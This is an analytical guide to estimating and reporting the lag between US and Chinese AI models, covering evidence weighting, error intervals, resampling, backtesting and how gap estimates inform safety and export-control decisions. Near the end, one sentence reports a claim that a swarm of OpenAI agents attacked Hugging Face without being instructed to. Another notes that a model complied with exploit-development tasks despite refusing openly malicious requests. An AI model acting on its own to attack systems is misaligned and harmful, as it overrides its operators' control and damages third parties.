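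The standard deviations can matter just as much. Suppose the analyst had trusted the compute figure more and given it a standard deviation of 2 months instead of 6. With independent errors, the combined lag would be 8.1 ± 1.1 months. This estimate would look more precise than before, even though the compute and benchmark readings would be much harder to reconcile. The formula for the combined standard deviation includes only the inputs' standard deviations, not how far apart their readings are.

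A check can catch this. For each input, the analyst divides the difference between the input's reading and the combined lag by the input's standard deviation, then squares the result. With three independent inputs, the sum of these squares should be about 2. It is 2.3 in the original example, but 13 when compute has a standard deviation of 2. A value that large would occur by chance about once in 700 times, so probably either at least one standard deviation is too small or the inputs are not measuring the same thing.

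Neither the weights nor this check reveals a bias that all the inputs share. If every reading is two months too short, the weighted average is also two months too short, because the weights add to 100%. In the example, the true lag would be about 7.8 months, but the result would still be 5.8 ± 1.3. This could happen if US developers hid both their strongest models and the computing power used to train them, and the experts had seen only public information. The analyst has to estimate such a bias from outside evidence and correct for it, or report a wider range.

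### Structured judgement

Some relevant evidence, such as the effect of immigration policy on research talent, can't sensibly be turned into a number of months. In structured judgement, the analyst lists the relevant factors, collects evidence on each, judges which side it favours and how strongly, and explains in prose, without numerical weights, how the factors lead to a conclusion.

For example, Recorded Future's analysts examined funding, regulation, talent, AI adoption, model performance, and computing power in a 2025 report on the United States and China. They judged that Chinese models were likely three to six months behind and that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in a lasting way by 2030. Under the US intelligence standard they use for expressing probability, "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%, so the chance that the lag was outside the three-to-six-month range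 was 20% to 45%.

A reader can start checking such a conclusion by finding out which evidence it depends on. The estimate of a three-to-six-month lag rests only on model performance and expert assessments. Removing the chapters on funding, talent and chips would not change it, because they support the separate judgement about 2030. A reader who assumes that all six topics contributed to the lag estimate will think its evidence is much broader than it is. Long reports that end in a single number often create this impression.

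The next check is to repeat the calculation. An appendix to the report gives the highest Arena rating from each country for every month from January 2024 to March 2025. In March 2025 the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, had 1,362 points. A US model first passed that score in November 2024, with 1,365, so the lag was four months. From May 2024 onwards, the same method gives lags of two to six months, averaging about four. Before then, the best Chinese models scored lower than any US figure in the appendix, so the lag can't be calculated. These results broadly support the published range, at least for a measure that depends on voters' preferences.

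The appendix gives less support to the report's claim that the lag was shortening. The gap in ratings fell from 125 points in January 2024 to 51 in May, but it was still 49 in March 2025. The lag grew from two months in May 2024 to six in November, fell to two when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and was four in March. New releases explain these changes better than a steady trend does.

A reader can also check whether the evidence on each factor points in the same direction as the conclusion. Recorded Future's analysts expected the gap in computing power to keep growing until 2030 if planned US investments went ahead, yet they expected the overall competition to become closer. The two forecasts are compatible if better methods, Chinese talent and espionage make up for the shortage of chips. The report mentions all three but does not estimate how much each would contribute, so someone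 who thinks chips matter more could accept all the evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

The main weakness of structured judgement is that the weights exist only in the analysts' heads, so readers cannot change one and see how the estimate changes. One remedy is to give the same evidence to a second group that has not seen the first group's conclusion. If the second group estimates a gap of eight to 12 months, the first group's estimate of three to six months depends heavily on who weighed the evidence.

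### Using benchmarks for the level and resources for the trend

An analyst using any of the three methods can mistakenly combine evidence about different times, because benchmarks measure existing models, while money and chips mostly affect later ones.

Averaging the two can also count the same disadvantage twice. If a follower had fewer chips last year, its current models are probably weaker as a result, and their benchmark scores already reflect this. In the invented example above, including compute raises the combined lag from 5 months to 5.5 when the experts have no weight. But the 14-month figure may be a good estimate of how far the follower is behind in compute. If so, it would be wrong to treat the difference between 14 and 5 months as random error, because the two figures measure different gaps.

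The alternative is to estimate the present lag from benchmarks and use resources to estimate how it will change. As with trend lines, the lag grows by 1 − b_F/b_L months every month, where b_F and b_L are the follower's and the leader's rates of progress. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the estimates of Ho and colleagues give a yearly gain in capability of

k ln(g) + m,

where k is about 0.168 and m, the yearly gain from better methods, is about 0.297.

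Suppose the lag is now seven months, and training compute grows fivefold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower. The leader gains 0.168 × ln(5) + 0.297 = 0.57 units a year, and the follower gains 0.168 × ln(3) + 0.297 = 0.48. The follower's pace is 85% of the leader's, so the lag grows by about 1.8 months a year and reaches 8.8 months after one year. With the lowest and highest values of k from the model families that Ho and colleagues studied, the lag grows by 1.3 to 2.0 months a year.

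This calculation assumes that both developers' methods improve equally fast. If the follower's methods improved about 29% faster, that would offset its slower growth in compute, and the lag would stay at seven months. A forecast therefore often depends mainly on how quickly the follower can learn from the leader. Chip counts don't measure this, so it is probably where experts are most useful.

Recorded Future's report makes more sense when the size of the lag and its trend are treated as separate judgements. The ratings and benchmarks put China's current lag at three to six months, and the chapters on chips, funding and talent are evidence about the trend. The report never calculates a rate of change, but separating the two judgements is still better than adding a few months to the lag to account for China having fewer chips.

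Resources can still help estimate the present gap when benchmark results are missing. If a developer has released nothing for a year, its computing power may be the best evidence of what it could have built. An analyst could then start with the lag estimated from its computing power and revise it when test results arrive. Resources are also useful for checking benchmark estimates. If a developer appears one month behind on benchmarks but 20 months behind on compute, the analyst should look for contaminated tests, distillation or unusually efficient training before averaging the two estimates.

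### Resource and capability data that rarely overlap

Estimating either a trend or the weights for a statistical average requires data on how resources and capability have been related in the past, which in practice means finding models with both a compute figure and a capability score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked public records for both figures on 62 AI systems, using evidence published up to 12 August 2026. Costa found training compute for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but both for only seven.

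Which data are missing also depends on whether a model is open-weight or closed. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a time horizon but only eight had a compute estimate, and none of those eight came out in 2026. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most US ones are closed, an analyst comparing the two countries tends to know how much compute the Chinese models used and how capable the US models are. That is not enough to estimate how compute affects capability.

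The shortage is less severe with other capability measures, such as the ECI. Costa selected the 62 systems for the audit instead of sampling them at random, so the percentages do not describe all frontier models. Even so, the compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026 are still missing.

The audit also shows how easily an analyst can overcount independent evidence. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources. If METR's tasks suit one developer's models, all 52 results may be biased in that developer's favor.

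Revisions to tests can also distort trends. Costa compared seven models' results on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon evaluation. Where one model's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. A change of version could therefore make an unchanged gap look like a growing lead. Seven models are too few to measure this effect accurately. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% stretching of the scale.

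These gaps in the data are a reason to use simple methods. A statistical average needs standard deviations and correlations, and there is often too little evidence to estimate them. The analyst then has to choose them by judgement, which makes the result less objective than it looks. Repeating the calculation with several plausible values shows whether the conclusion changes.

### Keeping the measures separate

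Costa concludes that no single score can replace a set of measures, each with a stated purpose. Some statisticians have long made the same argument about composite indices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* describes a dispute between aggregators, who think a single figure can capture something real and attract policymakers' attention, and non-aggregators, who would stop once they have a good set of indicators. The non-aggregators object mainly to the arbitrary weights used to combine the indicators.

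For the United States and China, a table of separate measures could look like this:

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind are Chinese models in general? | Epoch AI's average lag on the ECI since 2023 | 7 months |
| How far behind are open-weight models on cyber tasks? | UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| How much more computing power does the United States have? | AI chips by location since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
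| How much more money are US investors providing? | Private AI investment in 2025 | 23 to 1 |
| What do well-placed insiders believe? | Estimates from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | 6 to 9 months |

The first two rows describe the size of the gap, and the third and fourth are evidence about how it might change. The insiders' estimates are a partly independent check on the first two rows. Someone preparing for cyberattacks can use the second row directly, while someone deciding on export controls will care more about the third. An average of all five rows would help neither, and there is no sensible way to average a ratio of 23 to 1 with a lag of seven months.

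Such a table leaves the hardest step, combining the rows, to the reader. Busy officials may pick the row that supports what they already believe, or weight the rows worse than an analyst would. An analyst who has to give one number should therefore usually give the benchmark lag for the capability that matters to the decision, corrected for any known bias, with the likely trend beside it and the other measures underneath. Inverse-variance weighting is still useful within a row, for example to combine several evaluators' estimates of the same cyber lag.

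## Calculating how uncertain the estimate is

An estimate of benchmark lag should come with an interval that shows how far it could be from the true lag. Published intervals account for only some sources of error, so a narrow interval does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

### Sources of error

| Source of error | Question for the analyst | Do published intervals include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Would other questions of the same kind give the same score? | Usually |
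| Benchmarks | Would other benchmarks show the same gap? | Partly |
| Missing results | What would a model have scored on tests it never took? | Partly |
| Fitted model | Would another reasonable formula give a different gap? | Rarely |
| Dates | When did each model really become available? | Rarely |
| Shared bias | Does something push every estimate the same way? | No |

Error from the choice of tasks is the easiest to calculate. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score (roughly the typical size of the error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive, so the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, as CAISI reports.

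This figure doesn't include differences in how evaluators run a test. GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores, one from CAISI alone and one from the joint assessment with UK AISI, differ by 3 points. If each score had a standard error of 0.9 points, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, so the test conditions probably changed as well.

Missing results can make a score much less certain. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 90% interval is 3 points wide for Kimi K2.6 and 17 points wide for Qwen3-Max, probably because Qwen3-Max has few useful results. CAISI published no error estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro's inferred score on CTF-Archive.

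The dates used to calculate a lag are often uncertain. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, which roughly matched it, came out on 1 December 2025, 7.5 months after o3's release and 11.4 months after its announcement, though the announced version may have differed from the released one. Epoch AI treats release dates as certain, so its intervals don't include this uncertainty.

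Sources also report different kinds of interval. CAISI's table gives standard errors, and a range of one standard error either side of the estimate contains the true value about 68% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. Its charts of capability over time use 95% intervals (1.96 standard errors either side), while Epoch AI uses 90% intervals (1.64 either side). Ho and colleagues' error bars have no probability attached and show how far one model's score can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse. An analyst should convert intervals to the same confidence level before comparing them.

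### Resampling

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on altered copies of the data. Given nine benchmarks, a computer picks one at random, puts it back, and picks again until it has nine. Some benchmarks appear more than once and others not at all. The computer recalculates the gap from this set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval.

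What the computer picks determines what the interval means. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scores an average of 11.6 percentage points more than GLM-5.2:

| What the computer resamples | Question it answers | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within each benchmark | Would similar tasks give the same gap? | about 10 to 13 points |
| Whole benchmarks | Would a similar mix of benchmarks give the same gap? | about 5 to 19 points |

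The first interval uses CAISI's standard errors and treats the two models' errors as independent. The second interval is about four times as wide because the gap is 36 points on PortBench but less than 2 on each of the mathematics tests. Adding tasks to the same nine benchmarks would narrow only the first interval. The second is more relevant to someone who wants to know how the models compare on work in general.

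Resampling benchmarks treats them as a random sample from a larger collection, but CAISI chose these nine deliberately. The interval is therefore of little use for judging the gap on kinds of work that none of them covers.

The computer should pick related results together. ExploitBench tests models on 41 software flaws and awards up to 16 points for each, with more points for more powerful attacks. A model that gains full control of the program will usually have earned the easier points too. The computer should therefore pick whole flaws, because picking individual points would make the interval too narrow.

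An analyst can also resample models to measure how much a trend depends on which ones developers happened to release. If leaving out any one model changes the slope a lot, a forecast based on that slope is fragile.

Epoch AI resamples individual scores, such as one model's result on one benchmark, and refits the whole index each time. This gave a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points around the average 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The interval shows how much the gap depends on the particular scores in the database. It shows less about how much the gap depends on the choice of benchmarks, because a resample rarely removes every score from a widely used benchmark. Refitting the index with each benchmark left out in turn would be a simple additional check.

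### The error of a difference

In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a 90% interval of 148.4 to 159.3. This interval alone is consistent with very different lags. A score of 148.4 would put Kimi K2.6 below GPT-5, which came out 8.4 months earlier. A score of 159.3 would put it above every US model in the table that was already out when it was released, so there would be no lag.

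However, Gemini 3 Pro has an interval of almost the same width, from 150.8 to 161.4. Much of the error is in the scale itself, and it moves both models up or down together. The error in the gap is therefore much smaller than either interval suggests. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

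Gemini 3 Pro's lead is 1.9 points. The 90% interval for that lead would run from −5.7 to 9.4 points if the errors were independent, but only from about −0.5 to 4.2 if they had a correlation of 0.9.

Paired resampling avoids having to estimate the correlation. The computer calculates both scores from the same resample, subtracts one from the other and keeps only the difference. Four invented resamples show how this works:

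| Resample | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149.0 | 151.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 151.8 | 153.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 155.1 | 157.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 158.6 | 160.2 | 1.6 |

Each model's score varies by more than 9 points, but the difference between the models' scores varies by less than 1. Epoch AI uses paired resamples to decide whether an open-weight model has plausibly caught up with an earlier closed one. Outsiders with only the published intervals cannot reproduce this comparison, so anyone publishing an index should also publish the resamples.

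The May intervals are so wide because of how Epoch AI treated the anchor models, whose scores define the scale. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, yet the May table gives it an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, apparently because Epoch AI let its score vary between resamples. Epoch AI's current method produces many plausible sets of scores and rescales each set so that the two anchors, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keep their fixed scores and therefore have no interval. The September data also fix both anchors, and Kimi K2.6's interval is narrower there than in May, running from 149.4 to 152.6.

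Because Epoch AI fixes the anchors, every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Fixing the anchors does not mean that Epoch AI knows GPT-5's capability exactly. Models far from the anchors still have wide intervals, such as Claude Fable 5's, which runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Neighbouring models probably still share some of their error.

Even with fixed anchors, the correlation between score errors can change the lag. If the errors in the September scores were independent, Kimi K2.6 would have about a 9% chance of being at least as capable as Gemini 3 Pro. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 3%. Under Epoch AI's 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 would count as having caught up in the first case but not in the second, so its lag would be 4.3 months in the first and 5.0 months in the second.

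### The error of a lag

The error of a lag also depends on the trend that converts points into months. If D is the score gap and b is the leader's yearly gain, the lag in years is L = D/b. If D is 10% too high, L is 10% too high, and if b is 10% too high, L is about 10% too low. For small errors,

(error in L)/L ≈ (error in D)/D − (error in b)/b.

Squaring both sides and averaging over all possible errors gives

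(s_L/L)² = (s_D/D)² + (s_b/b)²,

where each s is a standard error. The cross term averages to zero if the errors in D and b are independent.

The 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points, or 15%. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year. A standard error of 10% for the trend seems reasonable, because Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.55 on their own scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The lag is therefore 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months. Its relative error is √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 18%, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 months and a 90% interval of roughly five to nine months.

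Most of this uncertainty comes from the gap. Even if the analyst knew the trend exactly, the standard error would be about one month.

The formula is an approximation, and it can overstate the error when the gap D and the trend b depend on the same scores. If the leader's newest model has too high a score, both D and b are too high, and the two errors partly cancel when D is divided by b. It is safer to recalculate D, b and their ratio in each resample. This also preserves any asymmetry in the interval, such as Epoch AI's interval of 7 to 11 around an estimate of 8.

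An analyst can add a suspected bias at this stage. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the open-weight gap may be too small, partly because leading companies do not always release their best models. Suppose the analyst thinks this makes the estimated lag too short by somewhere between zero and two months, with every value in that range equally likely. The central estimate rises by one month to 7.9 months, but the standard error hardly changes. A bias like this mostly shifts the interval rather than widening it, and collecting more benchmark results will not reveal it.

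### Uncertainty in a trend line

CAISI draws a shaded region called a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each country's trend line. The band shows which straight lines are plausible given the data. CAISI's test rejects any line that leaves the band at any point. At date t, the band extends above and below the fitted line by

W × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

Here n is the number of models used to fit the line, tᵢ are their release dates, t̄ is the average release date, and s is the typical distance of the models from the line. W is √(2F), where F is the 95% point of an F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. The band is narrowest at the average date and widens towards both ends, because changing the slope moves the ends of the line the most.

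Having few models widens the band in two ways. There is less information about where the line should be, and W has to be larger because s is itself uncertain. If releases are evenly spaced, the band at the newest model extends 3.4 × s either side of the line with five models, 1.8 × s with ten, and 1.1 × s with 20. CAISI used 35 models to fit its overall capability scale, but a model counts towards a country's line only if it beat all earlier models from that country and came out no earlier than o1, so each line is fitted to a small part of the data. The band is also widest at the ends of the line, and the newest end matters most for estimating a current gap.

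The band covers uncertainty about the trend, not about the next model, which may score well above or below it. Epoch AI's band for the ECI frontier also accounts for how far a new model may fall from the trend. For 16 July 2026, the trend is 163.4, and the 90% interval for a new leading model is 160.2 to 168.6.

scaling01's forward-looking interval, from 8.7 to 14.4 months, covers only uncertainty in the Chinese trend line. The calculation treats Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 as exact, although scaling01 gives it a 90% interval from 158 to 166.

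The effect of this omission is easiest to see for Moonshot alone. Its trend of 13.8 points a year reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 after 8.6 months. If Mythos Preview's true score were 158, Moonshot would need 6.0 months, and if it were 166, Moonshot would need 12.9. That range is wider than scaling01's interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months, so uncertainty about Mythos Preview's score matters more here than uncertainty about Moonshot's trend.

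### Rerunning the estimate with other choices

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the method or its assumptions are right. No amount of resampling with one method can measure it. The analyst has to rerun the estimate with every choice that a careful person could defend and see how much the answer changes. For Kimi K3, the results include:

| Choice | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| September ECI, counted from the first better US model | 4.4 |
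| September ECI, counted from the last US model that was no better | 5.3 |
| September ECI, gap to the best US model divided by 14 points a year | 4.4 |
| September ECI, gap to the US trend line divided by 14 points a year | 5.2 |
| July ECI, distance between the two countries' trend lines | 6.1 |
| September ECI, first better US model, counted to 1 September | 5.9 |
| Artificial Analysis index, interpolated | 1.5 |

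The last row counts from Kimi K3's release, like the first five. Six of the seven estimates are between 4.4 and 6.1 months. The Artificial Analysis index gives only 1.5 months, so the analyst must decide whether it measures the same thing as the others. For general capability, it is probably better to report 4.4 to 6.1 months and mention the Artificial Analysis estimate separately. That estimate may be the relevant one for everyday usefulness.

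The analyst should list the choices before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to call a choice indefensible because they dislike its result. A full check would also run every combination of choices and calculate an interval for each. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's developers said they planned to let users select their own benchmarks, which would make part of this work easier.

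A spread like this shows which assumptions matter, but it is not a 90% interval because it does not measure how likely each result is. The seven choices are not a random sample of possible methods, and adding five more versions of the ECI would make the result look more certain without providing new evidence.

### Testing a method on past gaps

Backtesting shows whether a method's errors are as small as its intervals imply. The analyst makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then compares it with what happened. Backtesting works well for forward-looking lags because the follower has since caught up with many of the leader's earlier models.

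The next table does this for three US models, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. Each forecast fits a straight line to the scores of record-setting Chinese models released up to the US model's release date, then extends it to the US model's score. The line starts in May 2024 in one version and with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 in the other.

| US model | Forecast from May 2024 data | Forecast from January 2025 data | Actual lag |
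|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0 months | 7.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 months | 9.7 months | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 months | 12.3 months | 7.1 months |

The average error is about three months, and neither starting date is clearly better. Forecasts based on the longer history were all too short, because that history included the jump that came with reasoning models. Forecasts based on the shorter history were close for GPT-5 but then underestimated the speed of Chinese progress.

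Three of the six forecasts missed by more than 2.8 months, which is half the width of scaling01's interval for Mythos Preview. A 90% interval should miss only about one time in ten, so that interval is probably too narrow. The evidence is limited, because the three gaps overlap in time and scaling01 had more data. The test also makes the forecasts look slightly more accurate than it should, because the September scores include results that nobody had in 2025. A strict backtest would use the scores published at the time.

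The choice of test dates also matters, because testing only on periods of steady progress would make the method look more accurate than it is. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were about to appear.

When there are too few past cases to test a method on, an analyst can simulate data with a known answer and check whether the method gives that answer. Ho and colleagues did this for a method that detects sudden accelerations in AI progress, and it detected one in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none. An analyst who claims that a gap has started to widen should run the same kind of check.

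### Revisions

Old estimates can change without any new models, because new test results shift scores across the whole index and Epoch AI may later change the anchors. Epoch AI's original data showed a Chinese lag of eight months in mid-December 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI had raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 144.6 to 146.5. With the same one-point tolerance, the December lag is now about six months.

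Even the new figure is sensitive to small changes in scores. It measures the lag from June 2025 because o3-pro, an OpenAI model released that month, scores 1.04 points above DeepSeek-V3.2. If the difference were 0.05 points smaller, the two models would count as equal, and the lag would be 4.3 months. When a rule has a sharp cut-off, the analyst should move the cut-off slightly and report whether the estimate changes much.

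Updating only one model's score can give the wrong gap, because the other model's score may have changed too. Kimi K3's provisional ECI score of 155.5 had risen to 157.3 by September, but Claude Fable 5's score rose from 160 to 162.5, so the gap between them grew from 4.5 to 5.2 points. Updating only Kimi K3's score would have given a gap of 2.7 points.

Analysts should save the edition of the index used for each estimate and recalculate old lags when a new edition appears. If recalculation typically changes old lags by two months, analysts should allow for at least that much error in a new lag, even if its published interval is narrower.

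## Reporting the estimate to people who must judge a risk

Officials, security teams and AI companies use gap estimates to make decisions. An analyst should find out what readers are deciding before choosing what to report, because the decision determines which lag they need to know and which mistake would hurt them most.

### Decisions that depend on a gap

A developer that wants more time for safety work has to consider who might overtake it. Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), have included commitments that depend on competitors since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear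 evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

"Highly capable" refers to automating AI research. The threshold is met when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. The relevant figure is therefore the forward-looking lag of Anthropic's closest competitor in automated AI research. That competitor is probably another US company, so the general lag between US and Chinese models is of little use.

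Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant" in months, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. Because the policy requires clear evidence, uncertainty about the lead makes a binding delay less likely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the new policy was that the old one gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that its models had reached a dangerous threshold, since that would trigger burdensome measures. The new condition gives Anthropic a similar reason to underestimate its lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but estimates from outsiders would make its judgement easier to check.

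Governments face a similar question about whole countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow down because AI now speeds up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so a lead of about seven months would not allow even one extra year.

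How strict this limit is depends on what the follower does. Suppose the leader is 8 ECI points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year. If the leader halves its pace and the follower keeps its own, the follower catches up after about 14 months. By then the leader is about seven months behind its original schedule, so the slowdown has gained exactly as much time as the leader was originally ahead. If the follower also slows by a quarter, because it has less new US work to learn from, catching up takes 27 months and the slowdown gains almost 14.

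ChinaTalk expects the follower to slow down in this way because Chinese developers rely heavily on US work. It also adds about two months to the measured lead to account for models that US companies have not released. The best available estimate for this decision is therefore a forward-looking lag in dangerous capabilities, including AI research. That estimate includes unreleased models and assumes a slower leader. A backward-looking lag on a general index is only a starting point for it.

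Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a research lead of a few months is the wrong thing to measure, because China could erase it overnight by stealing a model. He thinks the lead in computing power, which he puts at nine to one, is more durable. That is a good reason to report computing power separately, though this lead is less reassuring to someone who fears what a single stolen model could do.

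Defenders against cyberattacks need to know the forward-looking lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks. This lag should be measured from when a dangerous capability first appears anywhere, including in a restricted model, because that is when defenders can begin to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 4.2 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had a similar ability to build attacks. Safeguards are unlikely to give defenders much more time. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit.

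Export controls on chips mostly affect models that do not exist yet, so judging the controls means comparing two forecasts, such as the lag in 2029 with them and without them. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei believes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with better security, could widen the US lead over the next three to five years. A short lag today does not show that controls have failed, since it might have been even shorter without them.

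The relevant capability also depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to limit large-scale military use, the number of models China can run may matter more than the quality of the best one. If the aim is to protect US companies' sales, cost matters too. Kumari cites data from the measurement firm Larridin, in which some Chinese models could handle about 75% of the tracked engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of US models.

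### Why the tail matters more than the centre

The example in the section on combining evidence gave a lag of 5.5 months with a standard deviation of 1.5. A defender who needs three months to prepare wants to know the chance that the lag is shorter than that. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the chance of a lag below x is

Φ((x − m)/s),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Here (3 − 5.5)/1.5 is −1.67, which gives a chance of about 5%. With a standard deviation of 3 months, the result is −0.83, and the chance is about 20%. Both estimates have the same centre, but the defender would be caught out four times as often under the second.

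The same difference could decide whether Anthropic's promise applies. Suppose "clear evidence" meant a 95% chance that no competitor would catch up within three months. An estimated lead of 5.5 months would just meet that test if its standard deviation were 1.5 months, but clearly fail it if the standard deviation were 3 months.

The tail probability also depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of three months gives a 3% chance of a negative lag, meaning that the follower is already ahead. If the analyst can rule that out, a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive values, may fit better. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives an 18% chance of a lag under three months. With the smaller standard deviation, it gives 2%, compared with 5% under the normal distribution. An analyst should check a tail probability with more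 than one plausible distribution before reporting it to the nearest percent.

Rare events can matter even more. Suppose the lag is 5.5 ± 1.5 months if no theft occurs, but there is a 10% chance that someone steals the leader's model and cuts the lag to almost zero. Including that possibility raises the chance of a lag under three months from 5% to 14%. A standard deviation calculated from past benchmark scores would not account for theft unless one had already happened.

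### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose a company must decide how quickly to replace vulnerable software before an open-weight model can exploit it. Finishing earlier than necessary costs $1 million a month in overtime and disruption, while leaving the software vulnerable once the model is available costs $9 million a month.

Let F be the chance that the model arrives before the company's deadline. Moving the deadline back a little costs $9 million a month if the model arrives first and saves $1 million a month if it does not. The best deadline is the one at which these effects balance:

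9F = 1 × (1 − F), so F = 1/10.

The company should choose a deadline with only a 10% chance that the model arrives first. In general, that chance should be c/(c + h), where c is the loss from hurrying and h is the loss from being late.

| Standard deviation of the lag | Best deadline | Average cost with that deadline | Average cost if the deadline is 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3.6 months | $2.6 million | $6.0 million |
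| 3 months | 1.7 months | $5.3 million | $12.0 million |

Planning for the central estimate more than doubles the expected cost in both rows. The company also can't find the best deadline from the central estimate alone, because that estimate is 5.5 months in both.

Someone else may need the opposite end of the same distribution. For example, a developer deciding how long to hold back a model for safety work might judge that releasing it a month too early is nine times as bad as being overtaken a month before release. With a standard deviation of 1.5 months, that developer should hold the model for 7.4 months. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the answer is 5.5 months. Much of the dispute about slowing down is over how bad these outcomes are relative to each other, and a better estimate of the lag would not settle it.

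An analyst should not report a shorter lag "to be cautious". A short figure is cautious for the defender but might push a developer into releasing an unsafe model. It is better to publish the whole distribution, or at least several quantiles, and let each reader weigh the harm of an estimate that is too short against the harm of one that is too long.

### Standard words for likelihood and confidence

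Many readers will see words such as "likely" instead of a distribution. Two institutions have defined such words. US intelligence analysts follow the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a scale from a guidance note for its authors (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

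| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (ICD 203) or virtually certain (IPCC) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (ICD 203) or about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (ICD 203) or exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

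The IPCC's probability ranges overlap, unlike those in ICD 203, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" on the IPCC scale. An intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would call a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC scale would not. Anyone who uses these words should therefore name the scale or give the percentages.

Both standards separate likelihood, the chance that a statement is true, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that judgement is. Under ICD 203, confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analysts understand the subject. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is only 50%, but confidence in that figure is very high. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that a statement about a secret Chinese model is true, but with low confidence, because one leaked test result could change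 the figure completely.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake one for the other. An analyst could instead write: "An open-weight model will likely match this capability within six months. We have low confidence in this judgement because only one evaluator has tested the leading model." The IPCC rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. It uses both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, and generally adds a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high.

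CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier "by about 8 months" but gave no interval for the lag, so a reader cannot tell whether "about" would still cover six months, or ten. CAISI did give a 95% interval for each model's score, such as 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro, but these intervals are not enough to work out the uncertainty in the lag. If the errors in the scores of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were independent, the 460-point difference between them would be uncertain by about 40 points, or 9%. Nine percent of eight months is less than one month, but that figure leaves out doubts about the choice of tests, the trend and the dates.

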